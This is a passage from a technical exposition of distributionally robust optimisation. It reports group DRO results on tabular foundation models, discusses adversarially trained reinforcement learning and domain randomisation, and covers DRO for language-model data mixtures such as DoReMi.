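The method uses TabPFN's internal representations to cluster training examples that share a label, and treats each cluster as a group, so it doesn't need group labels. The first five rows of the table are averages over five datasets, where each test group combines the label with a yes-or-no attribute. Each of the other rows is an average over three settings from a census income dataset. Accuracies are in per cent.

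| Method and data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, five datasets | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| TabPFN, five datasets | 73.8 | 47.9 |
| TabPFN with ordinary fine-tuning, five datasets | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| GEORGE, an earlier method with clusters and group DRO, five datasets | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN with group DRO, five datasets | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| TabPFN, income within one state | 79.6 | 66.8 |
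| TabPFN with group DRO, income within one state | 79.2 | 71.1 |
| TabPFN, income from one state to another | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN with group DRO, income from one state to another | 78.5 | 68.3 |

The objective accounts for most of the gain on the five datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% when Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters by ERM, and 69.0% when they trained the entire model by group DRO. The method also raised the average worst-group accuracy of four other tabular foundation models on these datasets by 15 to 22 points.

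Both measures in the table give small groups more weight than their share of the data, so they don't show how accuracy changed on the original mixture. Part of the gain may come from balancing the labels, since the clusters never mix rows with different labels. On the income data the improvement is much smaller, and worst-group accuracy sometimes fell. It dropped from 77.0% to 70.9% in Massachusetts, and from 71.9% to 66.4% for a transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan.

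In the simulation, only the proportions of the true groups changed. Group DRO's set would include such a shift if the groups were known, but the adversary mixes clusters, and these mixtures need not reproduce a true group. The five datasets and the tests within one state have the same limitation. A transfer between states can also change the distributions within each group, and the target then lies outside any set of mixtures. Kim and colleagues tried a second set that allows the relation between inputs and labels to vary among several estimates and the inputs to move a short distance. It did better than the first set in these transfers, with a worst-group accuracy of 71.9%, but slightly worse on the five datasets, at 69.3%.

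### Trained adversaries in reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and the inner minimum over transition kernels has no closed form that a learner could evaluate at every state. One solution is to train the adversary as a second agent. When the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can train it. Training alternates between the two agents, keeping one fixed while the other improves.

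Pinto and co-authors introduced the best-known version in 2017 as robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Their agents controlled simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper, while the adversary pushed on parts of the body with limited force. The next-state distributions under all permitted forces form the ambiguity set, and the limit on the force acts as its radius. Because the agent and the adversary both choose from the current state without seeing each other's move, the set has the state-rectangular form.

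If the adversary has not found the worst kernel, training overestimates the agent's worst-case return. In the machine example, suppose the breakdown probability under fast running can be as high as 0.2, but the adversary has learned to raise it only to 0.15. Fast running then appears to be worth 8.03, slightly more than slow running, so the agent runs the machine fast, although the true worst case is 7.53.

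Alternating training can also cycle without converging. In the left-or-right problem with a shared p, an agent that always goes left leads the adversary to set p = 1. The agent then switches to the right, the adversary switches to p = 0, and neither settles on the optimal fair coin flip.

Pinto and co-authors tested adversarially trained agents with body masses and friction that differed from those in training, and reported that they performed better than agents trained without an adversary. The ambiguity set was not constructed to include these shifts. A heavier body behaves somewhat like one with an extra downward force on it, so the set may have contained a kernel close to the test kernel, but the experiment does not establish this. The adversarially trained agents also performed better when mass and friction were unchanged. No policy can beat the nominal optimum under the nominal kernel,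 so the agents trained without an adversary cannot have reached it, and part of the benefit must have come from better training rather than from protection against a worst case.

The usual alternative is domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulator's parameters from episode to episode and train for the highest average return. It needs no adversary, but the agent may do badly in some simulators if high returns in others outweigh the low ones. If the breakdown probability is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 with equal chances, fast running returns 10, 8.59 or 7.53, an average of 8.71. The agent trained with domain randomisation therefore runs the machine fast, while the robust agent runs it slowly for a guaranteed return of 8. At the nominal probability of 0.1, the randomised agent does better by 0.59. At 0.3, which neither agent was trained for, the robust agent does better by 1.29, but only because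 this change does not affect slow running.

Domain randomisation corresponds to training on groups with fixed weights in supervised learning. Such training came close to group DRO on two of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets, which gives some reason to expect that domain randomisation will be hard to beat when its range of simulators is well chosen. A fair comparison with robust reinforcement learning has to give both methods the same range, test them at several points inside and outside it, and report the average return as well as the worst.

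Recent benchmarks vary more than the dynamics. *Robust-Gymnasium* (Gu et al., 2025) offers more than sixty tasks and can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions as well as the environment. Gu et al. found significant weaknesses in every algorithm they tested, whether standard or robust. The theory of robust MDPs does not cover some of these disturbances. If noise corrupts the observations, for example, the agent no longer observes its true state, and no ambiguity set around the transition kernel can represent that.

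### Language models

Group DRO suits language modelling better than image classification in one respect. Text is never fully predictable, so the training loss seldom comes close to zero, and the adversary can still use differences in loss between groups. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Oren and co-authors, who in 2019 trained language models for the worst mixture of topics that overlaps sufficiently with the training data. For a model trained on restaurant and business reviews mixed with news, and tested only on reviews, this reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better) by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. Reviews were one component of the training mixture, so the test distribution was among the mixtures considered in training as long as reviews made up at least the assumed minimum share.

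The raw loss is a poor measure of which text needs more weight, because some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict. Suppose a model's loss is 3.6 on fiction and 1.5 on computer code, and a reference model's loss is 3.5 on fiction and 1.0 on code. Group DRO on the raw loss would put most of the weight on fiction, where there is little left to gain. If the reference model's loss is subtracted first, the difference is 0.1 on fiction and 0.5 on code, so group DRO puts most of the weight on code.

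In 2023, Xie and co-authors used this excess loss in DoReMi, a method for choosing the proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources in a training corpus. They ran group DRO on a 280-million-parameter model, recorded the average weight the adversary gave each source, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter model without DRO on data in those proportions. The large model's average accuracy on a set of downstream tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of a model trained on the corpus's default proportions, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps.

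Perplexity also improved on every source, including those with a reduced share. A single source lies inside the set of mixtures, but the downstream tasks do not, so no certificate covers the 6.5-point gain on them. DoReMi used DRO to find good fixed weights, then trained the final model with those weights and without an adversary. Its baseline was a mixture that nobody had optimised for the downstream tasks.

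Preference data, in which people say which of two answers they prefer, also come in groups. Ramesh and co-authors (2024) adapted preference training to give more weight to groups with a higher loss, and tested it on survey opinions from different countries. Compared with non-robust training, the worst-performing groups improved and the differences in loss between groups were smaller. Here too, the test used the same groups as training, so the result gives no evidence about people from countries missing from the data.
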